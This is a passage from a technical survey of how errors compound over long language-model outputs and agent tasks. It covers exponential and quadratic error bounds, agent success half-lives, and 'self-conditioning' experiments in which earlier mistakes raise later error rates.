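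This is a big improvement, but the decline is still exponential as long as key tokens make up a fixed share of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues therefore also hypothesize that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $k$ grows with the logarithm of $n$, success falls as a power of $n$. If $k$ grows with the square root of $n$, success falls as a stretched exponential, which declines more gently than an ordinary one. If $k$ stops growing and the other tokens become practically certain, success no longer depends on length.

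The evidence that $k$ grows slowly is weak. If the 9% share is constant, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$. Arbuzov and colleagues also point to systems that discard 99% of the context with little loss of accuracy, but a model can need little of its input and still have to make many decisions in its output. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark. In a sequel, *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) concede that reliability remains hard to achieve when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. That is probably the case for most large programming jobs.

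The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three for models that reason in writing. A commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it, so the probability of a wrong result can fall as the text gets longer. One could reply that such a text never left LeCun's tree of correct answers, because a correct ending was still possible, but then $e$ is the probability of an error that the model will never repair. That probability could be far below the rate of visible mistakes, and counting mistakes won't reveal it. The self-recovery that He and colleagues observed is a weaker kind of repair, since it restores fluency but not necessarily the facts.

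A program around the model can add repair as well. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each step and retries it up to $R$ times if the check fails. Suppose that, as long as all earlier results are correct, the check rejects an attempt with probability at most $\rho$, and a result that passes is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$. A step goes right if at least one attempt passes and the accepted result is correct, so for $n$ steps

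$$P(\text{all steps correct}) \ge \big[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\big]^n.$$

In their hypothetical example, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all attempts, each step allows 12 attempts, and 1 in 5,000 accepted results is wrong. The chance of success is then above 95%, and the task takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. If the rejected attempts really were wrong, the same model without a check would succeed less than once in $10^{30}$ tries. The bound still shrinks exponentially with $n$, but with enough retries the rate depends on the checker's mistakes, which further retries can't reduce.

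### How step accuracy limits length

If the hazard is constant, the formula also gives the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen probability of success $p$:

$$n_p = \frac{\ln p}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

A model with 99% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, ten times as many, though a gain of 0.9 percentage points is easy to overlook in a test of single steps. If the model has to succeed 99% of the time instead of 50%, 99.9% step accuracy is enough for only about 10 steps.

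### The quadratic bound

LeCun's formula gives the chance of an output with no errors, but many outputs are useful despite a few. Researchers in imitation learning instead measure the total loss from errors. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this loss can grow with the square of the length for behaviour cloning, which includes teacher forcing.

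Suppose an expert and a learner each make $n$ choices, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The learner has trained on the expert's runs and makes a wrong choice with probability $e$ in situations that the expert visits. Its behaviour elsewhere could be arbitrarily bad, so in the worst case every step from the first error onwards costs 1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short version of the argument. The first error comes at step $t$ with probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$, and it costs at most $n-t+1$, the number of steps left including that one. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

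$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} e(1-e)^{t-1}(n-t+1) \;\le\; e\sum_{t=1}^{n}(n-t+1) \;=\; e\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2} \;\le\; e\,n^2.$$

The sum on the left also can't exceed $n$, and its growth slows only after most runs have gone wrong. With an error rate of 1%, the sum is 0.53 for 10 steps and 37 for 100, so making a task ten times as long makes the sum about 70 times as large.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows when the growth is linear. It measures $e$ in the situations the learner itself reaches. It also defines $u$ as the most that a single wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

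For the proof, suppose the learner makes the first $t$ choices in a run and the expert makes the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more choice. On average, the learner gets that choice wrong with probability $e$, and a wrong choice adds at most $u$ to the cost. Going from a run by the expert alone to a run by the learner alone takes $n$ such moves, so the total extra cost is at most $u\,e\,n$.

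If the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with $n$. If the mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as $n$, and the bound is quadratic again. For a software agent, misspelling a variable name has a small $u$, while deleting the only copy of a file has a large one. Linear growth also requires the learner to have a low error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and Ross and colleagues designed a training algorithm called DAgger to achieve that low rate.

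### When length drops out

The quadratic bound describes the worst learner with a given error rate per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, ask instead how good a learner becomes after training on $m$ complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, the one language models use. Let $J$ be the average total reward of a run, $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn, and $|\Pi|$ the number of models that training can choose from. If the expert $\pi^*$ is deterministic and is itself one of these models, the trained model $\hat\pi$ satisfies

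$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps doesn't appear. On a task with a single pass-or-fail score at the end, $R$ is 1 and the guarantee is the same for any length. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = n$ and the loss grows linearly.

In the simplest case, where all the candidate models are deterministic, a counting argument explains this. A candidate that departs from the expert on a share $p$ of all runs has a $(1-p)^m$ chance of agreeing with all $m$ demonstrations. With a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, the chance that any candidate with $p$ above 0.18% agrees with them all is at most 1%. A longer run gives a model more opportunities to go wrong, which also makes a bad candidate easier to rule out from the data.

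This argument accounts for covariate shift even though the demonstrations contain only the expert's runs, because the model and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. With the logarithmic loss, the argument also applies to models that output probabilities, because the log-probability of a run is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps.

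Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As runs got longer, the gap between learner and expert stayed the same or shrank slightly. In simplified text-generation experiments, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut.

This result requires the model to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with length. It also requires the expert to be among the candidates, which statisticians call a well-specified model. If the expert makes random choices, as the source of ordinary text effectively does, the error shrinks with the square root of $m$ instead of with $m$. The error still doesn't depend on length if the total reward has a fixed limit.

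### What misspecification brings back

No network can represent the distribution of all text on the web exactly, and a small student model can't fully match a large teacher. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study what happens when no available model is exactly right. They compare distributions over whole texts using the squared Hellinger distance, which is near zero when two distributions are almost the same. In the cases they construct, the best available model is within a small distance $\eta$ of the truth, but next-token prediction yields a model whose distance is, up to a constant factor, at least $\eta n$ for texts of $n$ tokens, until $\eta n$ reaches the order of 1.

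As a simplified example, suppose model A is perfect on all but 1 text in 10,000, and on that text it gives every token a very low probability. Model B is slightly wrong at every token. Logarithmic loss adds up over tokens, so A's rare failures can make its average loss as high as B's, and training may produce B rather than A. Yet A would write a good text 9,999 times out of 10,000, while B becomes more likely to make an error the longer it writes.

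Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the training data contain enough information to avoid this growth. A known statistical method keeps the chosen model's error within a constant factor of the best model's, but it needs too much computation to be practical. Any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do no better, in the worst case, than a factor proportional to $n$, even when training includes situations the learner itself produces. They also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can do much better for one simple family of models.

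These worst cases don't show how badly misspecified a particular language model is, but they give a reason to expect errors to compound less in larger models, which can represent the training data more closely.

### Two toy models of errors that cause errors

So far, the hazard has described the risk of a first error. To see what happens afterwards, suppose a step is wrong with probability $e$ if the previous step was correct and with probability $q$ if the previous step was wrong. If $r_t$ is the share of runs that are wrong at step $t$, then

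$$r_{t+1} = e(1-r_t) + q\,r_t.$$

In the long run, $r$ stops changing. Setting $r_{t+1} = r_t$ gives

$$r_\infty = \frac{e}{e+1-q}.$$

For $e = 1\%$, the long-run error rate is 1% if $q$ is also 1%, 2% if $q$ is 50%, and 9% if $q$ is 90%. Even when errors make further errors much more likely, the rate levels off, because one correct step returns the risk to its original level. Ross and colleagues cite an extreme case, $q = 1-e$, in which the number of mistakes grows quadratically at first. The error rate in that case levels off at 50%.

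In the second model, every past error adds an amount $a$ to the risk of each later step, and the model never recovers from any of them. If $M_t$ is the expected number of errors in the first $t$ steps, the error rate at the next step is $e + aM_t$, and so

$$M_{t+1} = (1+a)M_t + e, \qquad r_{t+1} = e\,(1+a)^t.$$

The error rate now grows geometrically until it nears its maximum of 100%. The table compares the two models, with $e = 1\%$ throughout.

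| Step | No effect of past errors | $q$ = 50% | $q$ = 90% | Each past error adds 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 7.1% |
| 150 | 1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | about 19% |

A short experiment could easily mislead, since the model that ends in collapse has one of the lowest error rates at step 10. More importantly, the chance of completing 100 steps without any error is the same 37% in all four columns of the table, because past errors can't affect a run that has none. A score that counts only flawless runs therefore can't be used to tell whether errors cause more errors.

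### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Much of the evidence on real tasks comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. It defines the length of a task as the time people need for it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's own curve did. Each agent then has a half-life $T_{50}$, and its success rate on tasks of length $t$ is

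$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

If an agent's success rate has a half-life, meaning a task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, then doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time should then be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5$, or 0.32, times the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that dataset, METR estimated the 80% length at 15 minutes and the 50% length at 59 minutes. Their ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

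Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, and it was still above 20% at 12 hours, when eight half-lives would have left 0.4%. (Ord's text gives 6.25%, which is the value for four half-lives.)

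In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A new analysis had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = \exp\!\big[-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}\big].$$

The hazard is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls if $\kappa < 1$ and rises if $\kappa > 1$. The estimates of $\kappa$ were around 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task.

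*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that this conclusion doesn't follow. METR's curve compares short tasks with different, longer tasks, and tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate falls by 28% over the first ten minutes of task length but by only 9% between minutes 50 and 60, because nearly all the successes at that length are on the easier tasks. The apparent hazard falls steeply even though the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

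Zhao avoids the problem by using repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard within a task is constant, two runs carry the same total risk as one run of a task twice as long and equally difficult per minute. The chance that both runs succeed should therefore equal the single-run success rate at double the length. If it equals the success rate at less than double the length, the hazard rises within tasks.

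This test did not show a falling hazard for any model, and it pointed to a rising one for the five strongest models in METR's older dataset. In the newer dataset, the result depended on which tasks Zhao included. The evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for all ten leading models when he kept only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated.

Zhao's test assumes that runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Even if the test points to a rising hazard, the reason could be that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test the same task at several lengths.

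In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models, most of them small or old by the standards of 2026, on synthetic tasks such as keeping a ledger or following a chain of links with a tool. Exponential decay fitted the success rates better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the longer runs, however, step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third.

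As the toy models show, the risk of a first error can stay constant even if many errors follow it. Some of the fall in step accuracy may not involve new mistakes. For example, a wrong balance in a ledger makes later balances wrong even if the model does every later sum correctly.

Some of Mittal's curves fall much faster than an exponential. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs when the chain had 8 links. If the chance of failure were the same at every link, it would have succeeded in 76% of runs with 16 links, but it succeeded in only 13%.

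*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also reports a decline faster than exponential, based on 23,392 runs with ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant hazard predicts 33%. The average across all ten models fell more slowly than exponentially, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, where the same calculation gives 34%. It then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest tasks. Averaging over strong and weak models can flatten a curve, just as averaging over easy and hard tasks can, so these averages don't establish how success declines for any single model.

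### Collapse on repetitive tasks

The clearest departure from exponential decay comes from tasks that repeat one simple operation. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on shifting each letter of a string by one place in the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no tools, and an answer counted only if it was entirely correct. For most lengths, each model answered about 100 problems.

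A constant error rate failed to fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped suddenly. Hou and colleagues describe the drop with the formula

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ correct}) = \exp\!\big(-\beta_0\, n\, \alpha^{\,n-1}\big),$$

where $\beta_0$ is a basic error rate and $\alpha$ is an accumulation factor. If $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives ordinary exponential decay. The fitted values of $\alpha$ lay between 1.003 and 1.10. These seem close to 1, but with $\alpha = 1.02$ the effective error rate per step at a length of 100 is already seven times the basic rate. The length at which half of the answers were fully correct ranged from 7 to 344 operations.

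Three other two-parameter curves fitted the data about as well as this formula, and one of them fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases. The drop occurs at nearly the same length in all four curves, so its position is more certain than its exact shape.

Hou and colleagues infer from the drop that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones. That is possible, but the same curve would appear if errors were independent and each step became harder in a longer string, for example because the model lost track of its position. Errors that cause further errors are also a poor explanation for this score, since the first visible error already makes the answer wrong. They could still matter in models that write hidden reasoning before they answer, where a mistake may cause later errors without itself appearing in the final string.

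When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied the symbol strings in two separately prompted halves, the length at which it got half of them right rose from about 80 to 136. With three parts, it rose to 155. If the error rate were constant, splitting would make no difference, because the parts contain as many steps as the whole. The gain confirms that the error rate rose with length, but each part also began without the earlier text or any mistakes in it. Separating the effect of mistakes from the effect of length requires keeping the length fixed and varying the number of errors in the context, as experiments with running sums do.

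## Self-conditioning: errors that make further errors more likely

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built a task that let them control earlier mistakes and length separately, so they could distinguish the effects of the two. They found that errors make further errors more likely, and called this effect self-conditioning.

### A running sum

The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between -99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model has to reply with the sum of all the values so far. If "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth -31, the total after those two words is 57. The dictionary stays in the context and the user chooses the words, so the model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan. Each turn takes one lookup and one addition. In the main experiments, the models had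 to answer without writing out any reasoning.

Sinha and colleagues ran 100 sequences with each of seven open-weight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, models stayed nearly perfect over long runs. But accuracy declined slowly when a model had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when it also had to look the numbers up.

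Step accuracy checks whether the change from one total to the next matches the value of the word. Suppose the model answers 59 instead of 57, and the next word is "doubt", worth -64. The right total is now -7, but a model that adds correctly to its own last answer writes -5, which step accuracy counts as correct. If the researchers had marked the totals themselves, one slip would have made almost every later answer wrong, like the balances in Mittal's ledger task. With step accuracy, a model with a constant error rate produces a flat line, but the lines they measured went down.

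As a side effect of the rule, a model loses a point if it notices an old mistake and returns to the right total. This hardly matters for models that answer without reasoning. Even the largest of them couldn't reliably add up more than six values in one turn, so they had little chance of recomputing a sum of fifty.

### Histories with a chosen share of errors

To find out whether length or earlier mistakes caused the decline, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share would be wrong. They measured step accuracy at turn 100 for each share.

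When the history contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone reduced their accuracy. This effect was weaker in larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. Scale therefore didn't eliminate self-conditioning, although it did eliminate the effect of length, at least up to 100 turns.

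The paper makes a stronger claim in one caption, that self-conditioning increases with model size. This is harder to establish because a model with near 100% accuracy on a clean history has more room to get worse than one that already does badly.

This is good causal evidence, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. In ordinary runs, a difficult sequence could produce both early and late errors without one causing the other. However, the artificial errors may not resemble the ones a model would make. A history in which the total keeps changing by the wrong amount might also act as examples of a different task. Sinha and colleagues suggest something similar. Models can learn a task from examples in their context, which is called in-context learning, and the researchers' prompt relies on this by including a few solved examples. Self-conditioning may be the same ability applied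 to incorrect examples.

### Thinking models

The results were very different for thinking models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write out reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models at turn 100 was stable whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were.

Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step didn't have this effect. Gemma3 models still did worse after histories that contained errors when the researchers generated matching reasoning for the earlier turns. The researchers had to include that reasoning in the history because without it the models imitated the bare answers and stopped reasoning. The Qwen3 thinking models keep reasoning even though their earlier reasoning is removed from the context after each turn.

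Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or removing old reasoning may have weakened the influence of earlier turns. They also observed that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. The models must still have used the last total, because under the scoring rule a correct step has to start from it. But a model that takes only that number from the history and works out the rest afresh has little opportunity to pick up a pattern from the other 98 answers. If the models worked this way, they avoided the errors rather than learning to resist them, and the protection might not carry over to tasks that require rereading earlier work. Thinking models do perform worse when they retry a problem with their failed attempts still visible.

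Reasoning also greatly increased how many values a model could add up within one turn. When the user named many words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Partial fixes

For models without thinking, the most effective remedy was to hide most of the history. Sinha and colleagues kept only the latest few turns, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model stayed accurate. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total and the new word. Hiding turns also shortens the context, so the gain doesn't come only from removing errors. Hiding a mistake can even hurt performance if its effects persist outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found this with agents that had stored a wrong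 value.

Asking the model at each turn to verify its previous total, and recalculate if necessary, worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned in writing did better at first, but their long checks filled the context window, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only marginally.

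### Signs of the effect in agents

Keeping a running sum is very different from an agent's work, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated records of failed runs on three agent benchmarks: GAIA (questions for a general assistant), ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), and WebShop (shopping tasks on a simulated website). They looked for failures in which an agent kept repeating a mistake or misjudged its progress because of its own earlier output. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld, and 33% on WebShop resemble self-conditioning.

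These figures are weak evidence. The researchers classified the failures by reading the annotations, and they acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks. All the records come from failed runs, and nobody altered the histories to see whether the agent would have done better without the early mistake. In one WebShop run, the agent repeatedly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results. Its earlier searches may have led it to continue in the same way, but it may also not have known how to find the product. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises the same problem with other agent studies. Several results are consistent with the risk of failure rising after an error, but most are observational, and harder tasks could explain part of the pattern.

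### When a wrong value persists

A running sum requires several abilities at once. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, designed a task that scores them separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, worked through a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with its own earlier answers in the context. For each record it had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code in capital letters and add two integers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

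The count was right at all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. Copying and adding, which Serval calls local processing, also remained fairly reliable, with the risk of a first error staying between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, as its risk rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Self-conditioning could have caused that rise, so Serval also looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind in the context. There were 3 errors in 2,682 such steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 after it, and a second machine gave nearly the same result. Eight errors aren't many, but they suggest the rise doesn't depend on past mistakes. Late in a run there are more old codes to confuse with a new one, and some repeated codes had last appeared 300 steps earlier.

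Serval then replaced the number in the model's own answer, at about step 100, with one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number. Under the scoring rule used for the running sum, it made no further mistakes, because each new count was the previous one plus one. An error can therefore persist for a hundred steps, and spoil the final result, without any self-conditioning. In another 20 runs, each later message included a reminder of the true count, and the model returned to it within two steps.

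Even without a planted error, the count went wrong in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text preceded each record, while the error rate for local processing showed no clear change. An exact reminder before each record prevented every counting error over 200 steps, but with neutral text of the same length, 19 of 20 runs still had errors. A single reminder after the first error was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the right count, and 4 recovered but later went wrong again.

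The results come from one small model and a count that only goes up by one, so they don't contradict the decline in the running sum, which needs a lookup and a two-digit addition at each turn. But they show that a single error rate can hide opposite results for different parts of a task. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) found a similar split when models computed MD5, a standard checksum, through a long chain of tool calls. Arithmetic errors were rare, and most failed runs resulted from a single mistake in carrying intermediate values forward.

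### Earlier findings

Researchers had found related effects before 2025. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. In one test, the researchers placed three solved programming problems before a new one. Codex wrote worse code when those solutions had subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger versions of the model. Telling the model to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little.

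A preregistered test of GPT-3.5 used simple factual questions with two possible answers. One or two wrong answers earlier in the conversation made little difference. After ten, the model chose the wrong option about 70% of the time under most instructions. When the instructions told it to be as accurate or inaccurate as it had been before, four wrong answers were enough to raise the error rate above 90%. This shows that GPT-3.5 could detect that its earlier answers were wrong and continue the pattern on request.

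Other early work studied errors that lead to a particular next error. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) studied repetition in a 750-million-parameter model. When a sentence appeared a second time, the model gave more than 90% of its tokens a higher probability than it had the first time. The probability rose with each further repetition until it reached a ceiling, even for sentences made of random words. In the human-written text they used, only 0.02% of sentences repeated the one before.

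In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without working through several steps, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no", and when that answer was wrong, they followed it with a false justification. GPT-4 said that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 and 745 as its factors. When asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it correctly said no. Tested separately like this, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Any explanation that supports a wrong answer has to contain something false, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models produce one because training teaches them to continue a text consistently.

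Models can also repeat a specific wrong answer. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models answered difficult multiple-choice questions after seeing mistaken answers in the conversation. Over 75% of their wrong choices matched a mistake in the context. With four options and one mistake in the context, picking randomly among the wrong options would match that mistake 33% of the time. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer, whether or not it was right.

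Repetition, consistency and copying don't explain errors in the running sum as easily. The right answer changes at every turn, so there is no old answer to copy, and the model can stay consistent with a wrong total and still add the next value correctly. A general tendency to be wrong seems to carry over from earlier turns, as in the tests of Codex and GPT-3.5.

### Why a good predictor would do this

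A model trained to predict text has good reason to expect more errors after it has seen one. Imagine training texts by two kinds of author. Careful authors write 95% of the texts and get 1% of their answers wrong, while careless authors write the other 5% and get 20% wrong. Before it has seen any answers, a good predictor expects an error with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.0195,$$

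or about 2%. If the first answer is wrong, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the author is careless:

$$P(\text{careless} \mid \text{error}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.20}{0.0195} \approx 0.513.$$

The chance that the next answer is also wrong is then $0.487 \times 0.01 + 0.513 \times 0.20$, or 10.7%. One error has made another more than five times as likely. Longer histories follow the same rule:

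| Earlier answers | Probability that the author is careless | Chance that the next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.0% |
| 1 right | 4% | 1.8% |
| 1 wrong | 51% | 10.7% |
| 2 wrong | 95% | 19.1% |
| 92 right, 7 wrong | 17% | 4.2% |
| 91 right, 8 wrong | 84% | 16.9% |

The jump between seven and eight errors comes from allowing only two kinds of author. If the authors had a range of error rates, the prediction would rise gradually with the share of errors, which is closer to what Sinha and colleagues measured at turn 100.

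None of this makes a model worse over time on average. If the model samples from its own predictions, its first answer is wrong 1.95% of the time, and the predicted risk then jumps to 10.7%. In the other 98.05% of cases the risk drops slightly, to 1.78%. The average of the two, weighted by how often they occur, is 1.95% again. If $p_t$ is the predicted chance of an error at step $t$ and $h_t$ is the history before that step, then

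$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1} \mid h_t] = p_t.$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. In effect, 5% of the model's texts resemble a careless author's and 95% resemble a careful author's, as in its training data. Errors cluster in some texts, but the error rate across all texts is the same at step 100 as at step 1.

The average predicted risk rises in this example only if the model also makes slips that its own predictions don't account for. Suppose it has a 1% chance of miscalculating at every step where it would otherwise have given the right answer. Its first answer is then wrong 2.9% of the time instead of 1.95%. Each slip counts as evidence of a careless author, although it reveals nothing about the author, so the average predicted risk at the second step rises to 2.04%. An error rate above about 6.6% fits a careless author better than a careful one, so if more frequent slips push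 the rate that high, the model ends up writing as the careless author in practically every long run.

Language models don't follow the martingale rule exactly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, gave models a simple artificial dataset, let them extend it with their own samples, and checked whether the average prediction stayed the same. It stayed the same over short extensions but drifted over longer ones. In some settings Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all violated the rule. A real model's average error rate might therefore drift even without slips of the kind described above.

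The Bayesian account also has trouble explaining why Sinha and colleagues saw step accuracy decline over the turns at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable answer. Even a careless author is right 80% of the time, and wrong sums are spread over many different numbers, so the right total remains the most probable answer and the model should keep giving it. Length may explain some of the decline, because the researchers reran the ordinary task at that setting. The right answer may also be only slightly more probable than a wrong one at difficult steps, so that a history full of errors is enough to make the wrong one more probable.

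### A model's own actions as evidence

In the example with two authors, the model goes wrong when it treats its own error as evidence about the author. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this kind of mistake in general and calls it self-delusion. In the paper's simplest case, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show the expert's choices but not what the expert knew.

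The model predicts the expert's records perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert has chosen, it predicts a prize with certainty. If the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and again predicts a prize with certainty, because the chosen box contained the prize in every record. The right prediction is 50%, because the model's own choice, unlike the expert's, carries no information about the prize.

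To put this in symbols, let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the observation that follows. A model that treats its own action like the expert's computes

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The correct calculation leaves out the middle factor, the probability that an expert who knew $\theta$ would have chosen $a$:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

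The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from the theory of causation, marks an action as an intervention from outside the system that produced the data. The model may still learn from the consequences of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action. In the example with two authors, this rule would keep the probability of a careless author at 5% after the model's own error, so the chance of another error would remain about 2%.

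Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler choosing among five slot machines, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew the best machine and played it 60% of the time. In one run, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence of which machine was best played the same inferior machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only 5 times. Its repeated choices looked like those of an expert who knew this machine was best, and they outweighed the poor results. When the imitator treated its choices as interventions, it tried several machines and mostly ended up with the best one.

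Ordinary language-model training does not distinguish text that the model wrote from text that came from elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues expect this to do little harm if the observations contain plenty of information about the hidden fact, because the outside evidence then outweighs the model's own words. The danger is greatest when the context is ambiguous. They propose letting the model act during training and teaching it what an expert would have done at each point, whatever the model has just done.

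### How self-conditioning differs from exposure bias

Exposure bias and self-conditioning can both make the later part of a text worse than the beginning, but only exposure bias requires the model to be a bad predictor of its training text. Exposure bias includes only departures from the correct probabilities, which already reflect any tendency for errors to follow errors in the training text. A model that raises the chance of a second error from 2% to 10.7% predicts the two authors perfectly, so it has no exposure bias even though its errors make further errors more likely.

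Exposure bias can also occur without self-conditioning. A model may write a sentence that is true but so unusual that the model predicts the text after it poorly. No earlier error is involved, and a model that handled unusual sentences better wouldn't have the problem.

The two effects therefore respond differently to better prediction. More data and a larger network bring a model closer to the distribution of its training text, which should reduce exposure bias. They don't remove self-conditioning and could strengthen it, because a better predictor is quicker to pick up from earlier errors that the text has a careless author. The growing gap in the Codex experiment fits this. Ortega and colleagues draw the same contrast with DAgger, which trains a learner in situations it has reached itself. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, but the bias from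 self-delusion remains regardless of the model's capability or the amount of data. Removing that bias requires a different training objective, one that rewards a correct answer after any history. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers comes close to such an objective, and the stability of the Qwen3 thinking models is consistent with this.

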